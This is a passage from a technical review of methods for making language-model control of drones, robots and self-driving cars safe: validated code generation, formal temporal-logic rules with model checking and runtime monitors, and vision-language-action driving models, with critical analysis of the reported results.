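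However, TypeFly saves the most time, up to 62% of the wait, by starting each statement as soon as it arrives, while the model is still writing the rest. No software can then check the whole program before the drone moves, and the drone may already be halfway through the mission when the model writes a faulty last line.

Better prompts removed many basic errors. *GSCE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4-Turbo on 44 short movement tasks, such as "Fly 5 meters down, then fly 4 meters up." With general guidelines and a list of functions, the model succeeded 7.6% of the time. Adding written constraints, mainly about directions and coordinates, raised this to 51.5%. Adding three worked examples instead raised it to 66.7%, and adding both raised it to 90.9%. Many of the original failures must have come from missing information about the simulator's conventions.

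Longer tasks remained difficult, so the same group added a step that repairs the program. In *Large Language Model-Driven Closed-Loop UAV Operation with Semantic Observations* (2025), a system that later papers call CLG runs the program in a simulator and turns the recorded positions into sentences, such as "Move 5 meters West while facing North". An evaluator, a second instance of the model with its own instructions, compares these sentences with the task. If it finds an error, such as action 12 going west instead of east, it reports this to the generator, which rewrites the program. The table gives the success rates on 20 tasks of 6 to 19 actions, all with OpenAI's o3-mini.

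| Method | Success |
| --- | --- |
| No repair | 66.7% |
| The model reviews its own program's flight | 50.0% |
| Separate evaluator reads numerical positions | 73.3% |
| Separate evaluator reads sentences | 85.0% |

Self-review made the programs worse. The separate evaluator did much better, but it also had explicit rules and example flights for comparison, so the improvement may not have come from using a separate evaluator. It accepted 98.3% of correct flights and rejected 90% of incorrect ones. Success peaked after six rounds of repair, then declined slightly because further repairs introduced new errors.

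Wang, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Driven Corrective Robot Operation Code Generation with Static Text-Based Simulation*, then replaced the simulator with a language model that reads the program and describes the resulting flight step by step. On the same 20 tasks, this worked about as well as a real simulator, with success rates of 85% to 93%. Success was only 25% to 55% when a model just read the code and looked for mistakes, so working through the flight clearly helps. But these tasks can't depend much on physics if a model with no physics engine does about as well as a physics simulator. They mostly test whether the program gets its directions, distances and turns right.

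The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes several variants of this idea, including systems that write programs for groups of robots and one that compiles its programs into behaviour trees. These trees restrict what the robot can execute and provide feedback while it runs.

### A search that turns into tracking

Astu and Simmhan (2026), in *AeroGen*, moved from flight patterns to missions that use a camera. In one, the drone has to search an area of 8 by 4 metres for a person in a hazard vest and start tracking the person as soon as it finds them. For a larger field, a model might write something like this:

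```python
take_off(height=3)
person = None
for point in lanes(field, spacing=4):
    fly_to(point)
    person = camera.find("hazard vest")
    if person:
        break
while person:
    follow(person, distance=3)
    person = camera.find("hazard vest")
return_home()
```

Here `lanes` returns the end points of parallel passes across the field. The program checks for the vest only at the two ends of each pass, because `fly_to` doesn't finish until the drone arrives. This is easy to overlook, since every line is valid Python and the program seems to do what the operator asked. Checking during the flight would help, but the camera would still miss a strip about half a metre wide between passes. The passes are 4 metres apart, and from 3 metres up, a camera that points straight down with a 60-degree field of view covers a strip about 3.5 metres wide.

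The tracking loop stops the first time the camera misses the vest, perhaps because the person has bent down, and the drone then flies home even though it has just found them. If the camera keeps detecting the vest, the drone follows the person until its battery runs out, even across a road. A fixed maximum number of iterations, as in MiniSpec, would at least limit how long the drone follows.

A simulated flight would expose the first error if the simulated person stood in the middle of the field, but not if they stood at the end of a pass.

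AeroGen tries to prevent such errors by giving the model more information. Its prompt contains functions, rules and worked examples, and also describes the drone (including battery and sensors), the available detection software and computers, and the surroundings, including obstacles and permitted flight corridors. Astu and Simmhan tested it on five missions, five times each: delivery, a farm survey, cable inspection, radio-tower inspection, and search and track. All of the first programs succeeded with the full prompt, compared with 8% when the prompt contained only the functions, rules and examples. Leaving out the surroundings reduced success to 60%, and leaving out the detection software reduced it to 24%.

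Even a strong model needs this information. Claude Opus 4.8 completed none of the five missions with a simple prompt but succeeded in all 25 runs with the full one. With the full prompt, GPT-5.5 also succeeded in all 25 runs, and the older o3-mini succeeded in 64%. A perfect result over 25 runs is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 11%. The operator's requests were 70 to 102 words long and the programs were 70 to 407 lines, far more than most operators could check by eye before take-off. Astu and Simmhan recommend keeping simulation, geofences and emergency stops for real flights.

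### How AeroEval checks a program

Astu, Rabha and Simmhan (2026), in *AeroEval*, put a series of checks between the generator and the drone:

1. **Syntax.** A parser rejects anything that is not valid Python.
2. **Available functions.** Code compares each call with the functions that the platform offers, and a language model judges whether the order of the calls makes sense.
3. **Mission intent.** A language model picks out the phases, constraints and event responses in the request and looks for matching logic in the program. It can notice that a delivery program omits an address or never returns to the depot.
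4. **Simulated flight.** The program runs in Gazebo or AirSim, two physics-based simulators, which record the drone's path and any events.
5. **Judgement of the path.** If the task comes with a correct path, code checks that the flight has the same number of waypoints and that each is within 2 metres of the right place. Otherwise, a language model reads the positions as a list of numbers, along with the request and a written description of the drone and its surroundings.
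6. **Diagnosis.** If a check fails, the generator receives the name of the stage, the violation, the evidence and a suggested correction.

The new program starts again at the first check, because a repair to the path can break something else. If 15 programs fail, the system hands the mission to a person.

AeroEval completed 19 of the 20 navigation tasks from CLG, up from CLG's 11. It completed all nine that CLG had failed, but failed one that CLG had completed, a square flight at a set height and heading. Code checked the paths, so a language model's mistakes did not inflate the count. But this check requires the correct path in advance, and an operator who already had the correct waypoints could upload them as an ordinary mission. The 2-metre tolerance is also generous, since one of the tasks is a square with 5-metre sides.

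The improvement may also be smaller than it looks. CLG's own paper reported 85% success on these tasks with the same model, equivalent to 17 out of 20. AeroEval's paper reports 11 out of 20 for CLG and does not explain the difference.

The five missions from AeroGen are a better test because many different paths can be correct. In the next table, the first column of results shows AeroGen alone and the other two show AeroGen with AeroEval, again using o3-mini.

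| Mission | First program succeeded | Succeeded within 15 programs | Programs accepted, out of all written |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delivery | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 13 of 60 |
| Farm survey | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 75 |
| Cable inspection | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 11 |
| Radio-tower inspection | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 6 of 128 |
| Search and track | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 19 |
| Total | 17 of 50 | 44 of 50 | 48 of 293 |

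The paper gives the total number of accepted programs as both 48 and 44. A run should end with its first accepted program, so 44 would match the number of successful runs. The four extra acceptances are in the delivery and farm missions.

Of the 293 programs, 151 passed the checks on syntax, functions and intent, but 103 of those then failed in simulated flight. Relying on the first three checks alone would therefore have meant accepting about two bad programs for every good one.

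The late failures were often simple. In a separate experiment without the path check, the delivery drone flew straight through a building in eight of ten runs. The farm survey started from the wrong edge of the field in all ten, and the radio-tower drone always flew at the wrong altitude or left gaps in its coverage. A program that sends a drone through a building can look reasonable, because it contains the right destination and no reference to the building.

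In this experiment, 44% of runs succeeded with only the program checks, 56% with only the path check, and 88% with both. Some of the failures with only the path check came from calls to functions that the platform did not support. It makes sense that the two kinds of check catch different errors, but the 88% is puzzling. This experiment allowed four programs per run, while the main one allowed 15 and also reached 88%. Successful radio-tower runs in the main experiment needed about 11 programs on average, so a limit of four should have made several more runs fail, and the paper doesn't explain why it didn't.

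It is also unclear how much the diagnoses help. If they do, repaired programs should pass more often than first attempts. For deliveries, 20% of first programs passed, compared with 22% of all programs. The figures were 10% and 12% for the farm survey, 90% and 91% for cables, 50% and 53% for search and track, and 0% and 5% for radio towers. These numbers are small, but they suggest that much of the improvement came from trying again and discarding the failures. To test this, Astu and colleagues would need to compare AeroEval with a system that writes new programs without a diagnosis.

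Time is a bigger problem than money. A round of repair costs about 3 cents with o3-mini and 7 to 14 cents with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but a typical round with o3-mini takes between 49 and 585 seconds, depending on the mission, plus the simulated flight. A successful run takes about two minutes for search and track but up to 2.4 hours for radio towers. An operator who wants a bridge inspected before it rains might not get an approved program in time.

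### Whether an accepted program is a good one

If AeroEval works mainly by discarding bad programs, its value depends on how reliably it recognises them. The 88% success rate is the share of runs in which AeroEval's own validators accepted a program, so the share of missions with a correct program could be lower.

Astu and colleagues tested the path judge on 15 flights that experts had labelled. It accepted all three good flights, but also three of the 12 bad ones, a false acceptance rate of 25%. With so few flights, the true rate could be from about 9% to 53%.

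Repeated attempts make such mistakes more likely to matter. If the judge accepts a quarter of bad flights and its errors are independent, there is a 76% chance that at least one of five bad flights gets through:

1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.76.

A difficult mission gives the judge many bad flights to assess, and the run ends at the first one it wrongly accepts.

The paper's figures allow a rough estimate of how many bad flights the judge accepted. For delivery, farm and radio-tower missions, it rejected 103 flights and accepted 28. Suppose it never rejected a good flight and accepted only 9% of the bad ones, the low end of the range. There would then have been about 113 bad flights, and the judge would have accepted ten of them, more than a third of the 28. At a rate of 25%, it would have wrongly accepted 34 flights, more than it accepted in total, so the labelled flights were probably harder to judge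 than most. Even so, an 88% acceptance rate is weak evidence that 88% of the missions would go well.

One easily fixed cause is that the judge has no geometry software and works out from a list of positions and a written description whether the drone hit a building. A few lines of code could calculate whether a path crosses a box on the map, and would give the same answer every time. Code could also measure altitude, lane spacing and the area covered, leaving the language model to judge only what is hard to calculate.

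Another concern is that, in the default setting, o3-mini both wrote the programs and judged them. If it misunderstands "start from the east edge" when writing, it may misunderstand it in the same way when judging. It judged each of the 15 flights three times and gave the same verdict every time on 14 of them, but this consistency doesn't rule out the problem, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

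A different model would probably catch some of these errors, but not all. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with o3-mini on 13 of the 15 flights (87%). Since o3-mini was wrong about three flights and the two models disagreed about only two, Gemini must have made at least one of the same mistakes. Running a second judge takes little compute, so it would be sensible to require both to approve a flight.

Better generators send fewer bad programs to the judge, but their reported success rates are inconsistent. AeroGen's paper reports that first programs succeeded 64% of the time with o3-mini and 92% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. In AeroEval's paper, the same generator succeeded 34% and 42% of the time, respectively, on the same five types of mission. AeroEval ran all the missions in simulation and varied an obstacle between runs, but it is hard to see why this would halve Gemini's success rate. With AeroEval's checks,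 Gemini's rate rose to 94%. Astu and colleagues did not test AeroEval with GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, which made no errors in AeroGen's 25 runs. A validator would have fewer errors to find with such models, but the remaining errors may be the least obvious ones.

### What the simulator leaves out

Even a perfect judge would assess only the simulated flight. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of code generation, contrasts code, which is discrete and symbolic, with physical execution, which is continuous and partly random. `fly_to(point)` is a single step in a program, but a drone carrying it out has to deal with gusts of wind, errors in its estimate of its position and perhaps a wire that the map doesn't show.

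A missing wire is especially dangerous because it can defeat several checks at once. The generator and the path judge both rely on a description of the surroundings, and the simulator uses a model of the same place. If the wire is missing from both the description and the model, a program that flies the drone into it will run in simulation without a collision, and the judge will have no basis for rejecting the path.

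AeroEval tests each program on one flight, but a simulator could repeat the flight with different winds, camera errors and positions for the missing person. The search program above would soon fail such a test, because the person would sometimes be in the middle of the field. If a program flew 59 randomly varied missions without a failure, an engineer could be 95% confident that its failure rate was below 5% under those conditions. Guaranteeing that it works in every permitted case requires a proof, which formal rules are meant to provide.

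The real flights in AeroEval add little evidence. Astu and colleagues flew three accepted programs once each on a Tello, a small, inexpensive drone. All three succeeded, but that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%. The flights also avoided the main difficulties. An expert had reviewed each program, the routes were shortened, and the flights took place in an open field about 50 metres in radius, whereas the usual delivery failure in simulation was a collision with a building. The team did not fly the radio-tower mission, which had the lowest success rate.

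Some behaviour may not belong in a generated program. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Chat with UAV*, argue that obstacle avoidance is too complex for a script because the drone must process camera images, locate obstacles and keep recalculating its velocity. In their system, one model plans the task and another chooses how to carry it out, and the system can call conventional control algorithms when a script isn't enough. This division also suits the search program, where the model could write the search order, the condition for tracking and the time limit, while tested software keeps the drone away from trees.

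Generated programs are harder to use for instructions from a car passenger, who can't wait two minutes for a simulation before a lane change. They are better suited to developing the car's software. For example, *On Simulation-Guided LLM-based Code Generation for Safe Autonomous Driving Software* (2025) runs generated control code through a fixed set of critical traffic scenarios and returns rule-based assessments to the model for repair, according to Astu and colleagues. Engineers can test one program for weeks before the manufacturer sends it to many cars over the air. A drone operator who uses a new program for each mission has to finish the checks before that day's flight.

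## Translating the instruction into formal rules

To prove that every flight a plan allows is safe, engineers have to write both the plan and the safety rule in a language that lets a computer check whether the plan complies with the rule. "Keep away from people" is too vague for this. Engineers could replace it with "The distance to the nearest person is always at least 30 metres", but they would still need to specify how the drone measures that distance and how often.

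The operator's instruction, the model's plan and the safety rules can all be translated this way. Translation is easiest to justify for the safety rules, because an expert can check them once and then apply them to every mission. But in recent systems a language model does much of the translating, which brings back some of the unreliability that a formal language should remove.

### Checking the form of a mission

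The weakest formal check tests only whether a mission is written in the right format. *One For All* (Zuzuárregui, Toslak and Carpin, 2025) describes a planner for two farm robots, a wheeled one that takes measurements in a pistachio orchard and an arm with a camera. The farmer types a request, and GPT-4o writes the mission in XML, a text format with nested labels. Each robot has a schema that lists its actions, their parameters and how they can be combined. A validation program checks the mission against the schema and sends a log of any errors back to the model, which rewrites the mission. The robot can then carry out the mission, including any conditional steps, without contacting the model again, which is useful in orchards with poor network coverage.

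The researchers tried ten requests and checked the resulting missions by hand. Seven matched their requests. One of the successes had 11 tasks and four conditions, while one of the failures was the single movement "turn gripper left". A schema can't catch that kind of error, because a turn to the right has the same form as a turn to the left. Vague requests also led to valid missions that differed slightly from what the user wanted.

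### Rules for a driving system

A rule language can also specify when a vehicle should do something. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2024), in *μDrive*, designed one so that passengers could influence Apollo, an open-source driving system. This rule for junctions comes from Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *FIXDRIVE*:

| Part | Code | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | `entering_junction` | The rule can start when the car enters a junction |
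| Condition | `obstacle_distance_leq(20)` | An obstacle is within 20 metres |
| Condition | `is_traffic_light(green)` | The light ahead is green |
| Then | `cruise_speed(30)` | Apollo plans for 30 km/h by default |
| Until | `exiting_junction` | The setting lasts until the car leaves the junction |

The rule changes a setting in Apollo's planner, which still computes the trajectory. A passenger could read the rule and see roughly what it does, but it applies in fewer situations than it seems to. As Wang and colleagues describe the language, all the conditions must hold when the trigger occurs. If a cyclist is 25 metres away as the car enters the junction and 15 metres away a second later, the rule never starts.

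FixDrive uses a language model to write such rules after a simulated drive in which the car crashed, got stuck or broke a traffic law. It calculates from the drive's log how close the car was to a violation at each moment. It then sends GPT-4 Turbo a picture of the violation, a picture of an earlier near miss and the text of the rule the car broke. A schema ensures that the answer is a valid μDrive program, and a simulator replays the scene with the new program.

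Sun and colleagues generated 20 repairs for each of eight scenes in which Apollo on its own passed at most 20% of runs. The share that worked ranged from 15%, for a car stuck behind a stationary vehicle, to 100%, for running a red light and for speeding in fog or rain. With the most frequently successful repair for each scene, the car passed every run. Each repair cost about 8 cents and took less than 15 minutes. An earlier method that corrects the car's trajectory during the drive failed every run in four of the scenes.

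The perfect score is partly due to selection, because the researchers chose both the repairs and the definition of a near miss on the same scenes. That definition was the only one of seven settings that worked in all eight. A fairer test is the 269 standard scenarios that come with Apollo. With all 22 repair programs installed, the car finished 253 of them instead of 244, and accidents fell from nine to eight. The gain is modest, but it suggests that the repairs didn't make ordinary driving worse.

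A μDrive rule changes how the car plans, and only testing can show whether the change prevents collisions. To prove that a plan avoids a particular outcome, engineers need a language that describes that outcome directly.

### "Always", "eventually" and "until"

The usual choice is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed for computer programs in 1977. It starts from statements that are true or false at each step, such as "people are near", and joins them with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→). It then adds operators for time:

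- **G φ**, "always φ": φ is true now and at every later step.
- **F φ**, "eventually φ": φ is true now or at some later step.
- **φ U ψ**, "φ until ψ": ψ becomes true at some step, and φ is true at every step before that.
- **X φ**, "next φ": φ is true at the next step.

For the bridge inspection, `F photographed` means the drone must photograph the bridge at some point, and `¬landed U photographed` means it must not land before doing so.

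Consider the rule "always, if people are near, stay above 30 metres", or

G(near → high).

Suppose "near" means that the closest person is less than 50 metres away along the ground, and "high" means an altitude above 30 metres. Here is a three-step plan:

| Step | Closest person | Altitude | near | high | near → high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Fly towards the bridge | 200 m | 40 m | False | True | True |
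| 2. Cross the footpath | 10 m | 40 m | True | True | True |
| 3. Descend and photograph a pillar | 10 m | 20 m | True | False | False |

An "if … then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. The drone could therefore fly at any height in step 1. "Always" requires the last column to be true in every row, so the plan breaks the rule at step 3. The same plan satisfies F photographed, so it might look fine to someone who checks only whether the job gets done.

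A variant called signal temporal logic works with measured quantities and time limits, and also gives the margin by which a plan passes or fails. If d is the distance to the closest person and a is the altitude, the drone complies at any step where d is at least 50 or a is above 30. The margin at each step is

max(d − 50, a − 30),

which gives 150, 10 and −10 for the three steps. The margin for "always" is the smallest of these, −10, so the drone is 10 metres too low. FixDrive uses this kind of calculation to find near misses. Its rule against getting stuck combines two operators: at every moment, the car must either be close to its destination or eventually move, within 200 time steps.

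The check covers only the steps in the table. If the drone dipped to 20 metres between two rows and climbed again, the plan would still pass, so engineers have to make the steps short enough to catch such movements.

Some systems translate the operator's whole instruction and leave a solver to find the route. *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* (2026) uses a language model to turn a drone instruction into signal temporal logic, and an optimiser to look for a trajectory that satisfies the formula. If there isn't one, the system repairs part of the formula and tries again. The paper demonstrates this on a real drone in a search-and-rescue task. Such repairs need limits. In the footpath example, the system could drop the photograph or lower the minimum altitude, and dropping the photograph would be safer for the people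 on the path.

### From a program to an automaton

A program with loops and conditions can produce an unlimited number of sequences, so nobody can check them all in a table. In *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*, Yang, Ward and colleagues (2024) convert the program into a finite automaton, a diagram with a limited number of states and arrows between them. Software can then search the entire diagram.

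In their main example, a wheeled robot can sense whether a pedestrian is ahead, and it can drive or stop. The rule is

G(pedestrian → X ¬drive),

so whenever the robot observes a pedestrian, it must not drive in the next step. GPT-4o-mini wrote two programs for turning right at an intersection. The difference between them was roughly this:

```python
# Program 1
if pedestrian_ahead():
    stop()
drive()

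# Program 2
while pedestrian_ahead():
    stop()
drive()
```

The check has four stages:

1. A parser turns the program into a syntax tree, which shows, for example, that `stop()` belongs to the `if`.
2. Fixed rules convert each keyword into a piece of automaton. An `if` becomes a fork, and a `while` becomes a loop.
3. The software combines this automaton with a model of the surroundings in which a pedestrian can appear or disappear at any step. With n true-or-false readings, the surroundings have 2ⁿ possible states, which is 2 for one reading and 1,024 for ten.
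4. A program called a model checker searches the combined automaton for any path that breaks the rule. If it finds one, it returns the path as a counterexample.

Program 1 fails when a second pedestrian arrives after the robot has stopped for the first, because the robot drives off without looking again. Program 2 passes because it makes the robot look again after every stop. A simulation with one pedestrian would probably have shown both programs working, so AeroEval, which flies each program once, could easily miss this kind of error.

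The model checker also found a flaw in a program for fetching a backpack, in a case few testers would think to try. If someone took the backpack and refused to help, the robot would ask the next person for it without checking that the backpack was still there.

The proof covers only what the formula states. If `drive()` carries out the whole turn in one step, the proof doesn't cover a pedestrian who steps out halfway through, because Program 2 checks for pedestrians before the turn begins. The robot still needs ordinary obstacle detection while it moves.

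Checking a long mission as a single program can take a lot of computing, so Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about combining plans. The combined plan satisfies the safety rules if each part does and the step from one plan to the next doesn't break a rule. For example, if one plan ends just as the robot sees a pedestrian and the next begins by driving, each can be safe on its own, but the robot would drive immediately after seeing someone. The paper's introduction mentions only the first condition, that each part satisfies the rules.

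Even with that condition, the result doesn't hold for every safety rule. Suppose a drone may cross a railway at most three times per mission. Two plans that each cross it twice are both safe, and the handover between them can happen far from the tracks, but together they cross it four times. The result does hold for rules that concern a single step or link one step to the next, as all the rules in the paper do. For limits that add up over a mission, such as crossings or battery use, engineers have to check the combined plan or give each part its own share of the limit.

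Programs that pass verification can also be used as training data. Yang and colleagues trained the model on 100 of them, which raised the probability that its driving programs complied by over 50%, to nearly 100%. On tasks for other robots, the probability rose by 30% on average. Putting one worked example in the prompt helped about as much on the driving tasks and is much simpler. *SLoSa* (2026) applies the idea to models small enough to run on a robot's own computer. It uses a training reward that distinguishes between plans that have the wrong form, can't run, break a safety rule or miss the goal, and reports consistent improvements across model sizes and tasks.

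### Blocking a planner's next step

An automaton can also monitor a planner that chooses one action at a time. In *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023), a person writes the safety rules in English, a language model translates them into LTL, and an expert checks the formulas. Software then converts the formulas into an automaton. Whenever the planner proposes an action, the software determines which state the automaton would enter. If no permitted continuation exists from that state, the software blocks the action and tells the planner which rule the action would have broken.

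For example, one rule prohibits going to the bedside table before the bookshelf. When the planner proposed "walk to bedside_table", the software blocked the action and returned the reason, and the planner went to the bookshelf first.

The researchers tested this with GPT-4 on 20 tasks, each with up to five rules, in VirtualHome, the simulated household from the 2022 experiments. The table gives the percentage of runs that broke no rule.

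| Method | Visiting rooms | Handling objects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planner without the rules | 38% | 30% |
| Rules in the planner's prompt | 56% | 56% |
| Safety Chip, unchecked translation | 84% | 94% |
| Safety Chip, expert-checked translation | 100% | 100% |

Just putting the rules in the model's prompt works badly, and it works worse the more rules there are. On a real four-legged robot with more than five rules, the planner prompted this way broke at least one rule in every run.

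The 100% is less impressive than it looks because the test judged safety by the automaton's own states. A monitor that blocks every forbidden state should score 100% on such a test if it has the right formulas and accurate information. Comparing the last two rows is more useful because it shows the effect of mistranslation. The robot also completed fewer tasks with unchecked formulas, 76% and 88% of the two kinds compared with 98% of both with checked formulas, presumably because wrong rules blocked correct actions.

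Rules with "eventually" need particular care in such a monitor. In one example, the robot had delivered its book and tried to finish, but the software blocked this because the rules also required it to put mail on a table and visit a television and a statue. Blocking the robot is harmless indoors, but a drone with a nearly empty battery must be able to land even if it has not yet photographed the bridge, so an emergency landing should override such rules.

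In *SELP*, Wu, Xiong and colleagues try to reduce mistranslation without an expert. A language model paraphrases the instruction 20 times, and a translation model writes ten formulas for each paraphrase. Formulas that look different can mean the same thing, so software groups the 200 formulas by logical equivalence and picks one from the largest group. On drone instructions, this vote raised translation accuracy from 88.4% to 98.0%.

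Wu and colleagues argue that a majority vote gives high confidence as long as the model is right more than half the time. That would be true if its errors were independent. With 200 independent attempts at 88.4% accuracy, the majority would almost never be wrong. The 2% still wrong after voting must therefore be mostly instructions that the model misreads repeatedly, which more votes won't fix. Errors also accumulate across rules. If the 98% applied to each rule separately, all five rules in a five-rule mission would be correct only about 90% of the time (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90).

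SELP then applies the chosen formula as the planner generates the plan. Suppose the planner gives landmark A a probability of 0.75, B 0.19 and D 0.04, but the rules require the drone to visit B before A. SELP sets A's probability to zero and divides the others by the remaining 0.25. B rises to 0.76 and D to 0.16, and the planner chooses again. *Meta-Ctrl* (2026) uses a related technique and proves that every plan it produces has a valid form. With this technique, Llama 3 8B, a small open model, outperformed GPT-4o and o1-preview at putting actions in order on VirtualHome.

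The drone tests used a simulated building with 12 rooms and up to five rules about the order of visits. SELP produced plans that followed the whole instruction in 95.2% of 500 tasks, compared with 84.4% for Safety Chip and 37.6% for GPT-4 alone. An exhaustive search of the automaton succeeded in 84.6%, because it often ran out of time. SELP took about 6 seconds per plan, compared with 28 seconds for Safety Chip and 141 for the search.

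However, SELP's planner had been trained on about 37,000 drone plans from similar buildings. Without that training, its success rate was 77.8%, lower than Safety Chip's, so its advantage depends on having many examples from the same kind of place.

Safety Chip and SELP both need someone to state each rule. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) starts from three general rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone and avoid hazardous areas. Its system, RoboGuard, gives these to a second language model along with a semantic map, which records the names and relations of places and objects as well as their positions. The second model works through each rule and writes LTL formulas that apply it to the robot's surroundings, such as a ban on entering a particular region. This model never receives the operator's request, so the request can't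 influence the rules. An automaton then checks the planner's proposed plan. If the plan passes, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the system replaces the plan with the safety specification.

In simulated tests with requests designed to provoke dangerous behaviour, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that were executed from 92% to under 3%, and it allowed all the safe tasks. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the output always complies with the formulas, whatever the planner proposes. The failures came from missing or wrong formulas, for example when the second model had to identify a hammer as a possible weapon.

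### What the proof depends on

Mistranslation is the most serious objection to formal rules, because a wrong formula makes a wrong plan look proven correct. Even a good translator can get the word "before" wrong. "Don't enter the hangar before the tower clears you" seems to translate to ¬enter U cleared, where U means "until", but that formula also requires the clearance to arrive eventually. A drone that waits outside all day without being cleared would violate it. In Safety Chip's robot tests, the formulas for such rules use a weaker version of "until" without that requirement, but another example in the same paper uses the ordinary version.

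Yang and colleagues reply that an expert in logic should check each formula, which is easier than writing it. This works for permanent safety rules, but a farmer or bridge inspector with a new request each morning is unlikely to have such an expert available.

Zuzuárregui and Carpin offer a more practical reply in *As You Wish*, which describes a later version of the farm planner. One copy of Claude writes the mission, and a second copy translates the request into LTL without seeing the mission. Software then generates example sequences that the formula would allow, such as "go to the northernmost tree, take its temperature, find it low, measure CO₂". GPT-5 or a person compares these with the original request, so nobody has to read the formula itself. If they match, a model checker called SPIN tests the mission against the formula. If either check fails, the system sends back an error message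 for another attempt.

With GPT-5 as the judge, the system produced a correct and verified mission in 63 of 70 attempts. It detected 16 conflicts and resolved 10 of them. Comparing two separate translations is useful because they are less likely to contain the same mistake, though two copies of one model may still misread a sentence in the same way.

The weakest result came from a real farm, where a farmer asked for a 300-foot row of beans in a field that measured about 285 by 275 feet. The planner had those dimensions but still planned a route that would have taken the robot out of the field. A request to plant 300 feet is also among the missions with a 100% success rate, so the formal check evidently didn't catch the problem. The system uses a restricted form of LTL that can express tasks that end but leaves out "always". It can therefore check that the robot plants one crop and then another,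 but not that it always stays inside the field. Zuzuárregui and Carpin conclude that such systems also need rules that apply to every mission. A geofence is one such rule. Finding out whether a place is reachable needs a separate check on the map.

Another objection is that the logic depends on sensor data. If the camera misses the person on the footpath in step 3 of the earlier plan, "near" becomes false, so near → high becomes true and the monitor approves the descent. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee assumes perfect information about what is true. RoboGuard has the same weakness. In one test, the planner had to find a person and collide with them, and RoboGuard let the robot set off because the map was still empty. It created a rule against approaching the person only after the robot had found them.

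Engineers can reduce this risk by choosing the software's default for when sensor data is inconclusive. The drone could act as if people are nearby unless its camera has a clear view of empty ground. It would then stay high in fog or above trees, and its pictures would be worse. The added safety is usually worth the loss in picture quality, but this default doesn't help when the detector misses someone in clear view.

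A more practical objection is that the rules take a lot of work to write. Traffic laws differ between countries, and even between roads. One μDrive example lets a car go 10 km/h above the normal limit, because the law in Madeira permits this on one motorway in good weather. The rules can also only use conditions that the vehicle can detect. RoboGuard's general rules save much of this work, but a language model then has to interpret "harm" or "hazardous" in each place, and no proof covers that interpretation. Writing the rules by hand is probably worth the effort for a company that flies the same routes every day, but some automatic translation seems unavoidable for a drone that goes somewhere new each time.

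Ravichandran and colleagues also note that LTL may be unsuitable where the robot's physical dynamics are critical. A formula can forbid a car to enter a junction while a pedestrian is crossing, but if the car is already moving at 50 km/h when the pedestrian appears, its ability to stop in time depends on how quickly it can brake. A monitor that checks only the next action in a plan may detect the danger too late for any action to prevent it.

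## Letting the model steer as the scene changes

Most of the systems described so far make a plan, check it and then carry it out, but the scene can change in the meantime. After 20 seconds, a person walking at 1.4 metres per second will be 28 metres from the position PEACE used in its plan. A generated program can keep checking the scene as it runs, but it responds only to events that its loops and conditions cover. A monitor based on formal rules can block a bad action, but another component has to find a better one.

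Some instructions can't become a complete plan before departure. *AERIS* (Lou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone that has to follow a road, "turn left after passing the red-roofed building" and hover near a bridge. Few maps record the colour of roofs, so a planner usually couldn't calculate the turning point in advance, and the drone has to look for the building on the way.

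This is the best argument for the fourth approach, which keeps the model running throughout the journey so that it can respond to new camera images. The drawback is that there is no complete plan to check beforehand.

### From camera images to a trajectory

A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes images and words as input and produces movements. EMMA, an early driving example from 2024, adapted a model for text and images to understand traffic scenes and predict trajectories. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes a more recent system that also writes an explanation of each decision. It works in four steps:

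1. The model receives video from two front cameras and the car's recent motion. It can also take text, such as a passenger's command or a navigation instruction.
2. A vision-language model writes a short explanation that links a driving decision to its causes. At an all-way stop, for example, it might be that the car has to yield to a black SUV already in the intersection.
3. A second component, the action expert, generates 64 future points a tenth of a second apart, or about six seconds of driving.
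4. A controller follows this path until the model produces a new one from newer images.

The action expert uses a technique called flow matching, which *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) sets out. In training, engineers mix a recorded sequence of driving actions, a, with random noise, ε:

z = (1 − t)ε + ta.

The mixture changes from pure noise at t = 0 to the recorded driving at t = 1. The action expert learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the real actions. On the road, it starts from noise and follows the predicted direction until it reaches a usable sequence of actions. Each action is an acceleration and a curvature, which makes it easier to produce paths that a car can physically follow.

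The VLA model's output has much the same form as Autoware's target trajectory, so the model replaces the planning layers but not the controller. It steers by supplying a new path several times a second. In NVIDIA's road tests, each path took 99 milliseconds to generate.

The model seems to drive a little better when it writes explanations. On difficult recorded scenes, explanations reduced the average distance between the predicted and actual paths from 0.99 to 0.87 metres. But this measure uses the closest of six predicted paths, and a car can follow only one. In another of NVIDIA's tests, the single most likely path was off by about 2 metres.

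NVIDIA also let the model drive in 75 difficult simulated scenes of 20 seconds each. With explanations, the car left the road in 11% of scenes, compared with 17% without them, and came too close to another road user in 3%, compared with 4%. The second difference is well within the margin of error, and the other road users followed recorded paths, so they couldn't react to the car. These results are decent evidence that explanations help the car stay on the road, but not that they help it avoid other road users.

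The model has had at least two successors. Researchers have tested Alpamayo 1.5, and *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory* (2026) cites a model called Alpamayo 2 Super.

### Five levels of control

Engineers can give a model a role between only interpreting the request and flying the aircraft. *Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (Yuan, Deng and colleagues, 2025) proposes five levels for drones, each of which gives the model one more task.

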